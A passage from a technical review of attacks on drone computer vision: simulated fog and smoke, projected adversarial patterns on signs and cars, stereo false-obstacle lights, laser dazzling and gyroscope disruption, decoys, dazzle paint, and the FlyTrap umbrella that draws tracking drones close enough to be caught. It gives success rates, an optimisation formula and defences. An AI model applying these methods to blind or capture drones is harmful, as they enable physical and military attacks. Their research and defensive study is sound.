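Fog mainly made the detector miss drones. Recall fell from 0.919 in clear air to 0.382 at the third fog level, but when the detector did find a drone, it placed the box about as accurately as in clear air. False alarms also increased, and at the fourth level only a third of the boxes were correct.

The fog formula comes from earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, who reported nearly constant scores across the same ten settings. They had adapted their detector to fog and tested it on everyday objects. The 2026 team attributes the difference to the task, since a drone against a plain sky has little contrast to lose. Picture width may also contribute, because the formula puts thicker fog on wider pictures. Agarwal and colleagues worked partly with a standard collection of photographs about 500 pixels wide. At that width, the optical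 depth at the centre runs from 1.1 to 3.1, half of what the drone videos received at the same settings.

### What training on fog recovers

Developers can train a detector on fog by adding simulated fog to some of its labelled training images and otherwise training it as usual. Correcting the detector's mistakes on the foggy images shifts its weights towards cues that survive in fog, such as faint outlines, and away from fine texture, which disappears. This method adds no computation in flight.

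The gain was largest in the middle of the range. At setting 0.09, the score rose from 0.088 to 0.408 and recall rose from 0.187 to 0.760. Both detectors received identical pictures, so the information needed to find most of those drones was still in them. The clear-trained detector had failed because the pictures differed from those it was trained on. At the heaviest setting, training recovered only 13% of the loss, which suggests that most of the information was gone.

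The researchers found further evidence for this by varying the brightness of the fog, A, while keeping its thickness constant. Brighter fog lowered the clear-trained detector's score, although under the scattering model A does not affect the difference in grey levels between drone and sky. Some of the harm must therefore come from the changed look of the picture. The fog-trained detector was less sensitive to brightness, as one would expect if training had adapted it to that look. The team ran this comparison only once for each detector.

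Fog training lowered the score in clear air by 9.1%, from 0.567 to 0.515. At the lenient overlap threshold of 0.5, the score fell by only 2%, from 0.956 to 0.938, so much of the loss comes from slightly worse box placement. This might barely affect a drone that only has to keep an object in the middle of the picture, but it could matter more for one that estimates distance from the size of the box.

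Research on cars gives similar proportions. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Mai and colleagues simulated fog for a car's camera and laser scanner. The fog lowered their detector's score by 42.67 points. Mixed training recovered 26.72 of those points, or 63%, but reduced performance in clear air by 8.23%.

### Dehazing compared with retraining

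Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HazyDet*, tested both remedies on pictures taken from drones. They made 11,000 hazy pictures by adding fog to clear aerial photographs, with distances estimated by a model, and took another 600 photographs from drones in real fog over towns, countryside and coast. The objects are cars, trucks and buses. The results for Faster R-CNN, as mAP on the scale from 0 to 100, were:

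| Treatment | Simulated haze | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, no dehazing | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Same detector, dark channel prior | 44.0 | 20.6 |
| Same detector, best of nine dehazers (RIDCP) | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| Trained on simulated haze, then on 400 real foggy images | 48.7 | 33.4 |

Retraining helped more than dehazing in both simulated haze and real fog, and its lead was larger in real fog. Eight of the nine dehazers raised the score in simulated haze, by up to 5.3 points, but in real fog the best raised it by 2.7 points and three lowered it. The comparison somewhat favours retraining, because the 400 real images used for it come from the same collection as the 200 in the real-fog test. The retrained detector may have adapted to the camera and the kind of scene as well as to the fog.

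The team also built a detector that estimates how far away each part of the scene is instead of dehazing the image, since distant parts look hazier and smaller. It scored 38.7 in real fog, compared with 37.2 for the best existing detector they tested.

In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (July 2026) tested how dehazing and training on foggy images affect both detection and tracking. They used images of small drones against the sky and simulated fog with an optical depth of 0.4 to 3.6 at the farthest point. They trained three sizes of YOLO11 detector on sets in which 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the images were foggy. For detectors trained without fog, dehazing recovered part of the loss. For those trained with fog, dehazed images gave about the same scores as raw foggy ones, and sometimes slightly worse. Including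 some foggy images in training mattered more than the exact proportion.

They passed the detections to two trackers, ByteTrack and BoT-SORT, and measured multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and swapped identities) to object appearances. A perfect tracker scores 1, one that reports nothing scores 0, and one that makes more errors than there are object appearances scores below 0. The table shows results for ByteTrack with the middle-sized detector in the thickest fog.

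| Video | Clear air, clear-trained | Fog, clear-trained | Dehazed, clear-trained | Fog, fog-trained | Dehazed, fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.639 | 0.771 | 0.759 |
| 03 | 0.920 | 0.250 | 0.810 | 0.940 | 0.760 |
| 06 | 0.995 | 0.140 | 0.485 | 0.960 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.007 | −0.157 | 0.168 | 0.179 |

In three of the four videos, dehazing the images substantially improved a detector that had never trained on fog, but the fog-trained detector did even better without dehazing. In videos 03 and 06, dehazing made the fog-trained detector clearly worse. Video 10 was too hard for the system even in clear air.

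The sample is only four videos, and the other detector sizes did not always show the same pattern. On video 02, the largest fog-trained detector scored 0.181 on the raw foggy footage and 0.711 after dehazing. For the clear-trained version of the same detector, dehazing lowered the score from zero to −0.578, which means the detector produced many false alarms that a drone might follow.

Dehazing every frame also takes computing time and can damage frames that were already clear. *Input-Adaptive Gating of a Dehazing Front-End for On-Device Perception in Smoke-Obscured Environments* (2026) describes software that averages the dark channel over each frame and runs the dehazer only if the average exceeds a threshold. This makes sense in even fog, but in patchy smoke a single billow could cover the only vehicle in view while the frame's average stayed below the threshold.

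### Why a better-looking picture may be no easier to search

Developers usually judge a dehazer by how closely its output matches a clear photograph. The commonest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which comes from the average squared error over all pixels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / average squared error)

Higher values are better. Another measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images. It has a maximum of 1, which means a perfect match.

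Neither gives much weight to a small object. If a dehazer gets every pixel of a 640 × 360 frame wrong by 5 grey levels, the PSNR is 34.15. If it also erases a car of 14 × 6 pixels by painting it the colour of the road, an error of 40 levels, the PSNR only drops to 34.05, because the car covers less than 0.04% of the frame.

Tests by Feng and colleagues found only a loose connection between a dehazer's image-quality scores and how much it helped detection. RIDCP helped detection most, although its PSNR (16.15) and SSIM (0.718) were among the lowest of the nine dehazers. C2PNet had the best PSNR and SSIM but improved detection in real fog only a third as much.

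Pouladi and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from local flaws such as halos and distorted edges, which are minor on a large building but can change the whole outline of an object a few pixels across. Dehazed pictures also differ from both clear and foggy ones, so a detector trained on those two kinds may work less well on them. That would explain why detectors already adapted to fog gained so little from dehazing. The detectors in A2I2-Haze were trained on dehazed pictures, which may explain part of their large gains.

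Processing cannot recover detail that smoke has kept from reaching the camera. If smoke is so thick that the camera records the same picture with or without a car under it, any program must give the same answer. At the heaviest setting in the Anti-UAV300 study, 0.2% of the direct light gets through at the image centre, and even the difference between black and white shrinks to about half a grey level. Image files store whole levels, so hardly any trace of a drone remains there. The fog-trained detector still found a quarter of the drones at this setting, probably those further from the centre, where the mask is thinner.

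A learned dehazer can still output a sharp car in such a place, but the car would be a guess based on the pictures of cars on roads it was trained on.

### Does simulated fog predict results in drifting smoke?

The Anti-UAV300 study was an easy test of fog training because the training and test images had the same mask and the same ten settings. Pouladi and colleagues also generated all their fog the same way, including in the images they used to train their dehazer. Feng and colleagues trained VFNet on simulated haze and tested it on both simulated haze and real fog. It scored 49.5 on the simulated haze and 25.6 in real fog. Further training on the 400 real images raised its score in real fog to 35.6.

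The real photographs also show different places and a different mix of vehicles, so unrealistic fog doesn't account for all of that gap. After training on both kinds of image, Faster R-CNN scored 56.3 on cars in simulated haze and 54.2 in real fog, but its score fell from 30.5 to 12.5 on trucks and from 59.3 to 33.5 on buses. The 400 real training images contain about 13,000 cars but only about 350 trucks and 400 buses, so a shortage of examples is a likely cause of the larger drops.

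Simulated fog also has too little noise. All three studies use a formula that multiplies a finished photograph by the transmittance, which reduces the camera's noise along with the contrast. In a real camera, most of the noise arises after the light has passed through the smoke. If a car differs from the road by 40 grey levels, with noise of 2 levels, then at an optical depth of 2 the simulation reduces the difference to 5.4 levels and the noise to about 0.3, so the difference is still 20 times the noise. In real smoke, the noise stays near 2 levels and the ratio is below 3. Dehazing and fog training both depend on faint differences, so simulations probably overstate how much these methods can recover in thick smoke.

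Patchiness changes the result again, and the published recall figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. In steady fog at setting 0.07, the clear-trained detector has a recall of 0.38 and the fog-trained one 0.82. Smoke with the same average optical depth might instead cover the whole target at setting 0.14 half of the time and leave it clear for the other half. Averaging the recall in clear air and at setting 0.14 gives 0.46 for the clear-trained detector and 0.57 for the fog-trained one. The advantage of fog training shrinks from 43 points to 11 because it helps most at middling densities, and smoke that comes and goes is rarely at those densities. Real smoke falls between steady fog and this on-off pattern, and its moving edges may cause errors that the estimate ignores.

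Three of the studies tested the same dehazer, FFA-Net. In Pouladi and colleagues' simulated fog, it ranked second of four by PSNR and SSIM at every density. It raised Faster R-CNN's score by 1.7 points in Feng and colleagues' simulated haze and by 0.5 in their real fog, but lowered it by 0.9 in the real smoke of A2I2-Haze. The set-ups differ too much to compare the exact figures closely, but the benefit shrinks as the haze becomes more like smoke. FFA-Net is designed for even haze. Of the six existing dehazers that Narayanan and colleagues tested, the three built for uneven haze raised Faster R-CNN's score by 10.4 to 16.3 points, while the three built for even haze changed it by −0.9 to +7.5.

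An experienced firefighter who looked at early results from *Input-Adaptive Gating of a Dehazing Front-End for On-Device Perception in Smoke-Obscured Environments* objected that the synthetic haze did not look like a real fire. The team switched to real images, which left it with 110 training pairs in smoke and 55 in dense haze. Its smoke-removal test had 12 pairs.

None of these studies plots a detector's score against the measured transmittance of real smoke below a drone. A2I2-Haze has most of the data needed for such a plot, but its laser readings come from only two instruments, and Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that such readings can be highly localised in patchy smoke.

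## Projected patterns and light aimed at the lens

Unlike smoke, which blocks light, a projector or lamp adds light to the camera's image. Light projected onto an object can change its appearance enough for a detector to miss it. Light entering a pair of cameras that measure distance can make them register an obstacle that isn't there. Strong enough light dazzles a camera by saturating its sensor, which erases the detail in the image. Most measurements concern projected patterns, and nearly all of those come from indoor tests and road signs. The best flight tests concern false obstacles, and the evidence on dazzling is limited.

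### Projecting a pattern onto an object

A projector can only add light, so it cannot darken a surface, and the surface's own colour limits which colours it can produce. Suppose red paint reflects 60% of red light and 5% of blue light, and daylight supplies one unit of each. The paint reflects 0.60 units of red and 0.05 of blue. If a projector adds another unit of blue, the reflected blue rises only to 0.10, so the paint still looks red. Under the same light, white paint that reflects 80% of both colours would reflect 1.6 units of blue and 0.8 of red, and would look blue.

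A pattern computed on a digital picture may call for changes that no projector can make. Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, mention changes in shadowed areas and brightness beyond the projector's range. They trained a neural network to predict how a scene would look under a given projection, then searched for a faint pattern that would fool an image classifier. In one example, the classifier's output changed from a soccer ball, with a probability of 0.99, to a table lamp, with a probability of 0.63. The prediction holds only while the scene and the surrounding light stay the same, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but not on a street below a moving drone.

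The best-measured attack of this kind is on stop signs. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected a range of colours onto a real sign, filmed it, and trained a small model to predict what the camera would record. A program then adjusted the projected image until a detector's confidence in "stop sign" fell across simulated views from many distances and angles. The team projected the resulting image onto the sign in a lecture theatre and filmed it at several light levels, measured in lux, a unit for the light falling on a surface.

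The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. "Own pattern" means a pattern computed against the detector being tested, and "other pattern" means one computed against the other detector.

| Room light | YOLOv3, own pattern | YOLOv3, other pattern | Mask R-CNN, own pattern | Mask R-CNN, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 73.4% |
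| 300 lux | 96.5% | 32.0% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The attack almost always worked in a dim hall and mostly failed at 600 lux, slightly brighter than an ordinary office. The projector's white light was nearly seven times as strong as the room light in the darkest test, but 1.3 times in the brightest. On a sunny day, with about 18,000 lux on the sign, the projector would add only about 4% to that light. The researchers expect the attack to work below about 400 lux, roughly the light of a clear sky at sunset.

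The team also tested the attack on a private road shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, projecting patterns computed for the indoor tests onto a sign. As a car approached at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour, its camera filmed the sign from 18 metres away to about 7. Both detectors missed the sign in more than 77% of frames. The car's headlights made no noticeable difference, though the team expects full beam to spoil the pattern. A strong lamp on a drone might also spoil it at close range.

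The results for the "other pattern" matter because a person hiding from a drone rarely knows which detector it runs. In dim light, the patterns worked well against detectors they were not computed for. At 120 lux, patterns computed against either detector also defeated Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested. The team excluded frames from more than six metres away, where the service missed most of the plain signs. In brighter light, at 300 lux, a pattern computed against YOLOv3 made Mask R-CNN miss the sign in only 3.6% of frames.

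Mask R-CNN's resistance comes with slower processing. It took about 300 milliseconds per image, compared with 22 for YOLOv3, and a drone's onboard computer would probably be slower than the laboratory computer.

### From flat signs to vehicles

A stop sign suits this attack because it is flat, stands still and reflects light strongly. Cars have curved surfaces that distort a projected pattern, and the distortion changes with the viewing angle. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) modelled this distortion as well as predicting colour. They tested the attack indoors on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with the camera up to 20 degrees to either side.

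The headline result, that YOLOv3 missed the car in 100% of frames, applies to the dimmest light, 100 lux, and to views within 7.5 degrees of the centre. The average miss rates are much lower. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the car at 1.5 metres.

| Room light | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
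| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

Mask R-CNN missed the model car in about a quarter of frames without the projected pattern, so counting every miss under attack would overstate the pattern's effect. At 200 lux the pattern raised the miss rate by only 6 percentage points, and at 500 lux the detector did slightly better with the pattern than without it.

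The study confirms the 2021 findings that room light quickly weakens the attack and that Mask R-CNN is harder to fool than YOLOv3. It also suggests that near-perfect results on a flat sign don't carry over to a vehicle. The researchers limit the attack to objects that are stationary or moving slowly relative to the projector. They assume that the attacker knows the detector's internal workings and can practise on an identical object.

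The task is even harder against a drone, which sees the roof and bonnet of a car as well as the sides, from angles that change as it flies. In daylight, the upper surfaces also receive the most light. A projected pattern is easier to see in the dark, but a drone that flies at night may use a thermal camera, and a visible pattern barely changes how warm a car is. The two detectors date from 2018 and 2017, so the success rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

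### Defences against projected patterns

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three defences, all on classifiers that name a sign's type from a cropped picture, and none on a full detector.

SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the classifier's decision. It pastes this region onto other pictures and raises an alarm if their classifications change. This works against stickers because they are small and have the same effect wherever they appear. A projection can cover the whole sign, so there is no small region to find. SentiNet failed to detect between 93% and 100% of the attack frames.

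Another defence randomly resizes and shifts each picture before classification to try to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. It failed because the attackers had already tuned the pattern to survive such changes. In brighter light, at 600 lux, the share of frames in which one classifier failed to recognise the sign rose from 13% to 51% with the defence, because the classifier performed poorly on the resized pictures.

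Adversarial training was the most effective defence. Developers compute disturbances that fool the classifier and add them to the training pictures with the correct labels. At 120 lux, this cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 20% on one classifier and 0.06% on the other, while accuracy on undisturbed test pictures fell by about 0.4 percentage points. But Lovisotto and colleagues point out that they did not compute new patterns against the retrained classifiers, so a determined attacker might regain some of the lost success.

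Zhou, Yan and Liu propose adversarial training and checks for objects that suddenly disappear from the video, but tested neither. They also warn against software that finds and deletes suspicious patches. If the projection covers most of a car, deleting the patch also deletes most of the car.

### Moving patterns on the ground

Many drones have a second camera that points down and helps them hover. It picks out easily recognised features on the ground and measures how far they move between frames, a technique called optical flow. According to *Drones security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Padua, the software treats the ground as stationary, so it interprets any movement in the picture as the drone drifting.

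A moving pattern breaks this assumption. If the texture below the drone slides east, the software calculates that the drone has drifted west and flies it east to compensate, so the drone follows the pattern. No detector is involved, and the main camera may still have a clear view of whatever the drone was tracking.

Davidson, Wu and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016) by manipulating the surroundings that the sensor measures. They attacked the Lucas-Kanade method, a standard way to compute optical flow, in simulation and on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and one with the APM 2.5 ArduCopter controller. Both are old designs, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in the method than of how a current drone would behave.

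As a defence, Davidson and colleagues used RANSAC (random sample consensus), which repeatedly picks a few of the tracked features at random, works out what movement they imply, and keeps the movement that fits the most features. Suppose the camera tracks 100 features, of which 70 lie on still pavement and 30 on a pattern that moves 10 pixels. A plain average gives a drift of 3 pixels, but RANSAC finds none because most of the features are still. If the pattern contains 70 of the features, RANSAC accepts the false movement and discards the features on the real ground. A drone hovering low over a plain floor is therefore at more risk than one high above a street, where a projection would cover a small part of the view. The team also introduced a weighted version that they describe as more robust.

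### False obstacles between two cameras

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses set side by side. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one appears at almost the same position. The difference, called disparity, gives the distance:

distance = focal length × spacing of the lenses / disparity

With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 0.12 metres apart, an object with a disparity of 12 pixels is 7 metres away, and one with a disparity of 84 pixels is 1 metre away. The formula gives the right distance only if the software has matched the same object in both pictures.

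In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) used two lights to cause false matches. One light looked brighter through the left lens and the other through the right, so the software paired the brightest spots in the two pictures even though they came from different lights. In the example above, a mismatch that raised the disparity from 12 to 84 pixels would make lights 7 metres away look like an obstacle 1 metre away.

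Lens flare gave the team another source of false matches. A little of the light entering a lens bounces between its glass surfaces and lands elsewhere on the sensor, often as a greenish spot on the opposite side of the picture's centre from the light source. The software can match the spots in the two cameras' pictures with each other. At night the attack sometimes worked even when the lights were outside the cameras' field of view.

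The team tested the attack outdoors on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a consumer drone that reacts to obstacles less than 6 metres away. At their default brightness, the projectors created false obstacles within that range from up to 13 metres away at night and 7 metres by day. The paper's summary gives 15 and 8 metres, but at 15 metres the only false obstacle appeared 16 metres away, too far to trigger a reaction. The team tried each arrangement of the lights only three times per experiment, so the exact limits are uncertain.

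In flight, the drone stopped in front of the false obstacle even while the pilot pushed the stick forward, because obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. In another test, the drone drifted off course while automatically following a subject about 7 metres from the attacker. This second test is the most direct evidence that light can disrupt a drone's pursuit, but the light acted through obstacle avoidance, and the target-following program may have worked correctly throughout.

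The flights were slow and low, at 1 metre a second and a height of 2 to 3 metres. The attack worked in rain, snow and wind, but Zhou and colleagues report that high speed, greater height and strong daylight could each make it fail. Their "day" tests were at about 4,000 lux, less than a quarter of the 18,000 lux of a sunny day. In brighter surroundings, automatic exposure darkens the lights in the picture, and the background becomes clear enough for correct matching. Speed also shortens the time available, as a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 13 metres in 1.3 seconds.

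The attack also depends on the drone braking for obstacles. Braking keeps a camera drone from crashing, but a drone built to crash into its target may lack obstacle avoidance or switch it off for the final approach.

Newer matching software was still vulnerable in the team's tests. When they fed doctored or recorded pictures to three neural networks that estimate depth, the mismatched lights produced a false nearby object in all three. The lens-flare spots had no effect on one of them, AANet, perhaps because it smoothed them away.

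The countermeasures were less effective than one might expect:

- Intel's RealSense camera combines stereo vision with an infrared pattern that it projects onto the scene. The false obstacle remained in every test with this feature switched on, probably because the attacker's light washed out the infrared pattern.
- Polarising film on the lens removed glare from the sun and other strong lights, but it did not stop the light beams or the lens flare.
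- A lens hood blocks some light from outside the field of view. It does nothing about lights in view, and it narrows what the camera can see.

The researchers also suggest looking for saturated pixels, which they did not test, and expect that combining the cameras with a laser scanner could defeat the attack. The attack works against only one stereo camera at a time. *Security and Privacy in the Age of Drones* (Nassi, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) describes a Skydio drone that uses 13 cameras to avoid collisions. If several of them cover the same area, a false obstacle that appears in the images from only one pair should be easier to reject.

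### Saturating the sensor

Dazzling works by saturating the sensor with light, so it needs no pattern or false match. In the earlier example, a car at grey level 60 is on a road at grey level 100. If glare adds 120 levels to both, the camera records 180 and 220, and the difference of 40 remains. If it adds 180, the car reaches 240 but the road stops at the maximum of 255, so the difference shrinks to 15. If it adds 200, both reach 255 and the camera can no longer distinguish the car from the road.

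Automatic exposure can bring the picture back within range, but it also reduces contrast. If the glare amounts to 2,000 levels, the camera has to cut its exposure to about a tenth. It then records the car as 206 and the road as 210, a difference of only 4 levels, which noise can easily hide. Glare is usually strongest around the light source, so a lamp beside a vehicle may hide that vehicle but leave the rest of the street visible.

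The closest recent measurements come from road vehicles. *PaniCar* (2025) examines frame by frame how a car's flashing emergency lights affect four detectors. The flare changed the range of tones in the image of the car, and the resulting loss of detections depended on the detector and on the colour and rhythm of the lights. Under blue lights, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames at a high confidence threshold of 0.9. Lower thresholds keep more detections during the flashes but also produce more false alarms.

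Emergency lights are a poor substitute for a laser, whose single-colour beam stays narrow over long distances and so can deliver far more light to a small lens. *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025) cites work on how laser dazzling disrupts template matching in thermal video, which is relevant because single-object trackers also search for a stored picture of the target. But neither the road tests nor the work on stereo cameras gives a figure for how much recall a drone's detector loses under a laser, so the range and reliability of dazzling against a flying drone remain open questions.

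*Learning to See Through Flare* also cites several forms of protection. One uses complementary wavelength bands, so that a laser that blinds the camera in one band doesn't blind it in another. Another uses liquid-crystal devices that darken by themselves in strong light. Zhou and colleagues note that tamper-detection software easily recognises a blinded camera, though this doesn't restore the picture. Dazzling normally ends some time after the light does, but a strong enough laser permanently damages the sensor.

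### Blurring the picture with laser-made sound

A laser can also disturb a drone's camera without shining into it. Camera mounts use gyroscopes, which measure rotation, to cancel the drone's shaking. The gyroscopes in consumer drones contain tiny vibrating parts, and sound at the right pitch shakes them and produces false readings. The mount then corrects for movements that never happened, which blurs the picture.

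In *Threat Modeling Laser-Induced Acoustic Interference in Computer Vision-Assisted Vehicles*, Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) used a pulsed laser to make sound that disturbs a gyroscope, either by breaking down air near the sensor or by burning the plastic around it. In the laboratory, a bare gyroscope's readings swung by up to 3 radians a second, about 300 times the sensor's normal noise.

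An intact drone was harder to disturb. The team aimed the laser at a stationary DJI Mavic 2 Pro, whose gyroscope sits in the middle of the body behind thick plastic and metal. The video blurred visibly only when the laser burned the drone's surface at the beam's focus, a few centimetres from the lens. Sound made in the air had no visible effect. The tests therefore don't show that the method works at a distance or without damage, the advantages a laser was meant to have over a loudspeaker.

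The paper's best-known figure, an average fall of 41.1% in mAP for the detector YOLOv8, comes from simulated blur. The researchers estimated the blur in the most blurred frame of a three-second video and applied a similar blur to existing pictures of car parks and of drones. They never ran the detector on a drone under attack, and using the most blurred frame biases the result towards a larger fall.

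The published table also gives identical laser results for the two sets of pictures on all four measures, including an mAP of 0.562, although their scores without blur differ. This may be a copying error, in which case at least one of the two drops used to calculate the average is wrong. Results with blur from a loudspeaker are similar, with mAP between 0.535 and 0.605, so a large loss from this kind of blur is still plausible.

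Two larger detectors lost less, about 14% and 19% of their mAP. Shamsi and colleagues suggest that models with at least 60 million parameters resist the blur better than the YOLOv8 version they tested, which had 3.2 million. But they tested the larger models on everyday photographs from COCO and YOLOv8 on the pictures of car parks and drones, so the different images may explain part of the gap.

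## Decoys, painted vehicles and printed patterns

People on the ground can also mislead a drone by changing the objects in front of its camera. A decoy shows a detector the features of a vehicle or person where there is none. Dazzle paint makes a real vehicle look unlike the vehicles in the training images. An adversarial pattern is computed to make a particular model err. Unlike projected patterns, these all work in full daylight. The best evidence comes from flights in which a printed umbrella made consumer drones fly towards the person they were following. The evidence that a pattern can hide a vehicle from a drone overhead is much weaker, and measurements of decoys and dazzle paint are scarce.

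### Decoys

A detector responds to outlines, proportions and shading, so a plywood truck that reproduces these can score as high as a steel one. More training on real trucks does not help the detector tell them apart, because the dummy resembles them. Developers would need pictures of dummies labelled as dummies, and dummies and real trucks would have to look different from the air.

Accounts of dummy tanks that drew enemy fire are a poor guide to whether dummies fool detectors, because in most cases a person looked at a picture and chose the target. A person may notice that a tank has left no tracks in the mud or has not moved for a week, but a detector that processes single frames uses neither clue. However, a dummy that convinces a person at a glance may lack a texture that the detector relies on.

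*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) used toy vehicles for another purpose, but its results also show that a detector can classify toys as vehicles. The study photographed die-cast models from above, where a 9-centimetre model at 80 centimetres spans as many pixels as a 4.5-metre car at 40 metres. The detector found the vehicle in 23 of the 24 photographs taken without a pattern on it. A drone with height data could reject a toy as too small, but this check would not expose a full-size dummy. The conditions were also easy, with only two models and a camera almost directly above them.

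Xie and colleagues tested a flat decoy against trackers while developing FlyTrap, their patterned umbrella. They digitally pasted photographs of tracked people onto an umbrella in drone video. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box shrank onto part of the umbrella and kept a high enough confidence. The team averaged the share of successful frames over a range of strict and lenient limits. The photographs, which closely match the tracker's template, scored 36.0%, slightly more than a basic optimised pattern at 33.9%. Their score fell to 12.6% with different people in different places.

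None of these experiments flew a drone over a full-size dummy vehicle. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) left for future work the related question of whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full car park. A dummy that looks real on an ordinary camera may still look wrong on a thermal one.

### Dazzle paint on Russian vehicles

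Navies painted bold shapes on ships in the First World War to make it harder for people to judge a ship's course. Stripes have also appeared on Russian military vehicles. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) describes them as an attempt to confuse computer vision models, made as Ukraine stepped up an AI-assisted drone campaign against Russian logistics in June 2026.

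Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, explains the effect as distribution shift, meaning that the painted vehicles no longer look like the images the model was trained on. High-contrast stripes add strong edges that trucks in the training images lack, and break up the edges between roof, bonnet and windscreen. The painter needs no access to the enemy's model, a practical advantage over a computed pattern.

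Humphreys expects any particular paint job to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the army could then change the paint so that they had to retrain it again. According to the laboratory, Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and Ukrainian forces confirm that they keep adapting.

This explanation is plausible, but the laboratory gives no measured effect, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one. A useful test would be to film the same trucks in the same places with and without stripes, and compare recall at the drone's confidence threshold. Without such a test, we cannot tell whether the stripes hide most trucks, a few or none. Armies also have reasons to try camouflage before they know it works.

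The fog experiments are some indirect evidence that retraining would help. Training on foggy images restored much of the lost recall where the picture still contained enough information. Stripes remove less information than fog, since a painted truck keeps its size, outline and shadow. A model trained on striped trucks might find them more easily than plain ones, because few other objects on a road have such stripes. A person watching the drone's video might also notice them sooner.

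### How a model is used to compute a pattern

An adversarial pattern starts from a model and a set of pictures. A program places a trial pattern on the object in each picture, runs the model, and changes the pattern in whatever direction lowers the detection score. It repeats this many times. A pattern tuned to a single picture would fail as soon as the drone moved, so the program averages over many conditions:

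P* = arg min over P of E[ s(x ⊕ T(P)) ]

Here P is the pattern and x is a picture of the object. T is a random change of view, light and scale, and ⊕ means placing the changed pattern in the picture. The score s is the model's confidence that the object is there. E is the average over pictures and changes, and P* is the pattern with the lowest average score. Shrestha and colleagues trace this averaging to Athalye and colleagues, who called it expectation over transformation.

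Suppose one pattern gives a detection score of 0.1 from directly above and 0.9 from three other angles, while another gives 0.4 from all four. The program selects the second pattern because its average score is 0.40, compared with 0.70 for the first. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides the object from all four angles, while the first hides it only from above.

Printed patterns are less effective when they must work on many vehicles and from many views. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A printable pattern fitted to a single frame erased 26.2% of vehicle pixels outside the area it covered, while one that had to work across many vehicles and views erased only 3.0%. Pictures in which a small patch makes a whole vehicle vanish may therefore show a pattern that works only in that picture.

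An attacker who does not know which vision model the drone uses has to compute the pattern against a substitute and hope that it also works on the drone's model, which researchers call "transfer".

### FlyTrap, the umbrella that pulls a drone closer

Most patterns aim to lower the score. FlyTrap instead keeps the tracker's confidence high, so that the drone acts on the result, but makes the tracker's box too small, which draws the drone closer. Xie and colleagues chose this because a drone that loses its target can search for it again or ask its operator to reselect it, whereas a drone that comes close enough can be caught or knocked down.

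The drone flies forward until the box regains its original size. Xie and colleagues calculate where it stops:

final distance = λ × r × starting distance

Here λ is the umbrella's length divided by the person's, and r is the false box's length divided by the umbrella's. If the umbrella is half as long as the person and the box is 40% as long as the umbrella, a drone that starts at 12 metres stops at 2.4 metres. A box with half the umbrella's area is 0.71 times as long as the umbrella, so with λ = 1 the drone would stop at 71% of its starting distance. The team mistakenly states that such a box halves the distance.

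With a basic pattern, the tracker locks onto one fixed part of the umbrella, so r stays about the same and the drone stops. To draw the drone closer, the team simulated how the umbrella looks throughout the approach and optimised the pattern for every stage. As the camera gets closer and picks up finer detail, the tracker locks onto smaller and smaller parts of the pattern. In digital tests on four trackers, this raised the average score from 33.9% to 53.6%. When tested with people and places not used to compute it, the pattern still scored 34.0%, compared with 12.6% for the photographs.

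The team then printed patterns on umbrellas and reported success rates of up to 100%. For safety, a person carried the drone forward in those tests instead of flying it, stopping when the tracking box returned to its original size. One test counted any final distance of 9 metres or less as close enough for a net gun. The drone started 6 to 12 metres away, so some trials met that target before the umbrella opened. The 0.5-metre target, close enough for a collision, is much more informative. The two progressive patterns met it in every trial, and the basic patterns met it in none.

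### The flights with commercial drones

The strongest evidence comes from three consumer drones whose tracking software the team could not inspect. Each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m (net gun) | Within 6 m (false-obstacle attack) | Within 0.5 m (collision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
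| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

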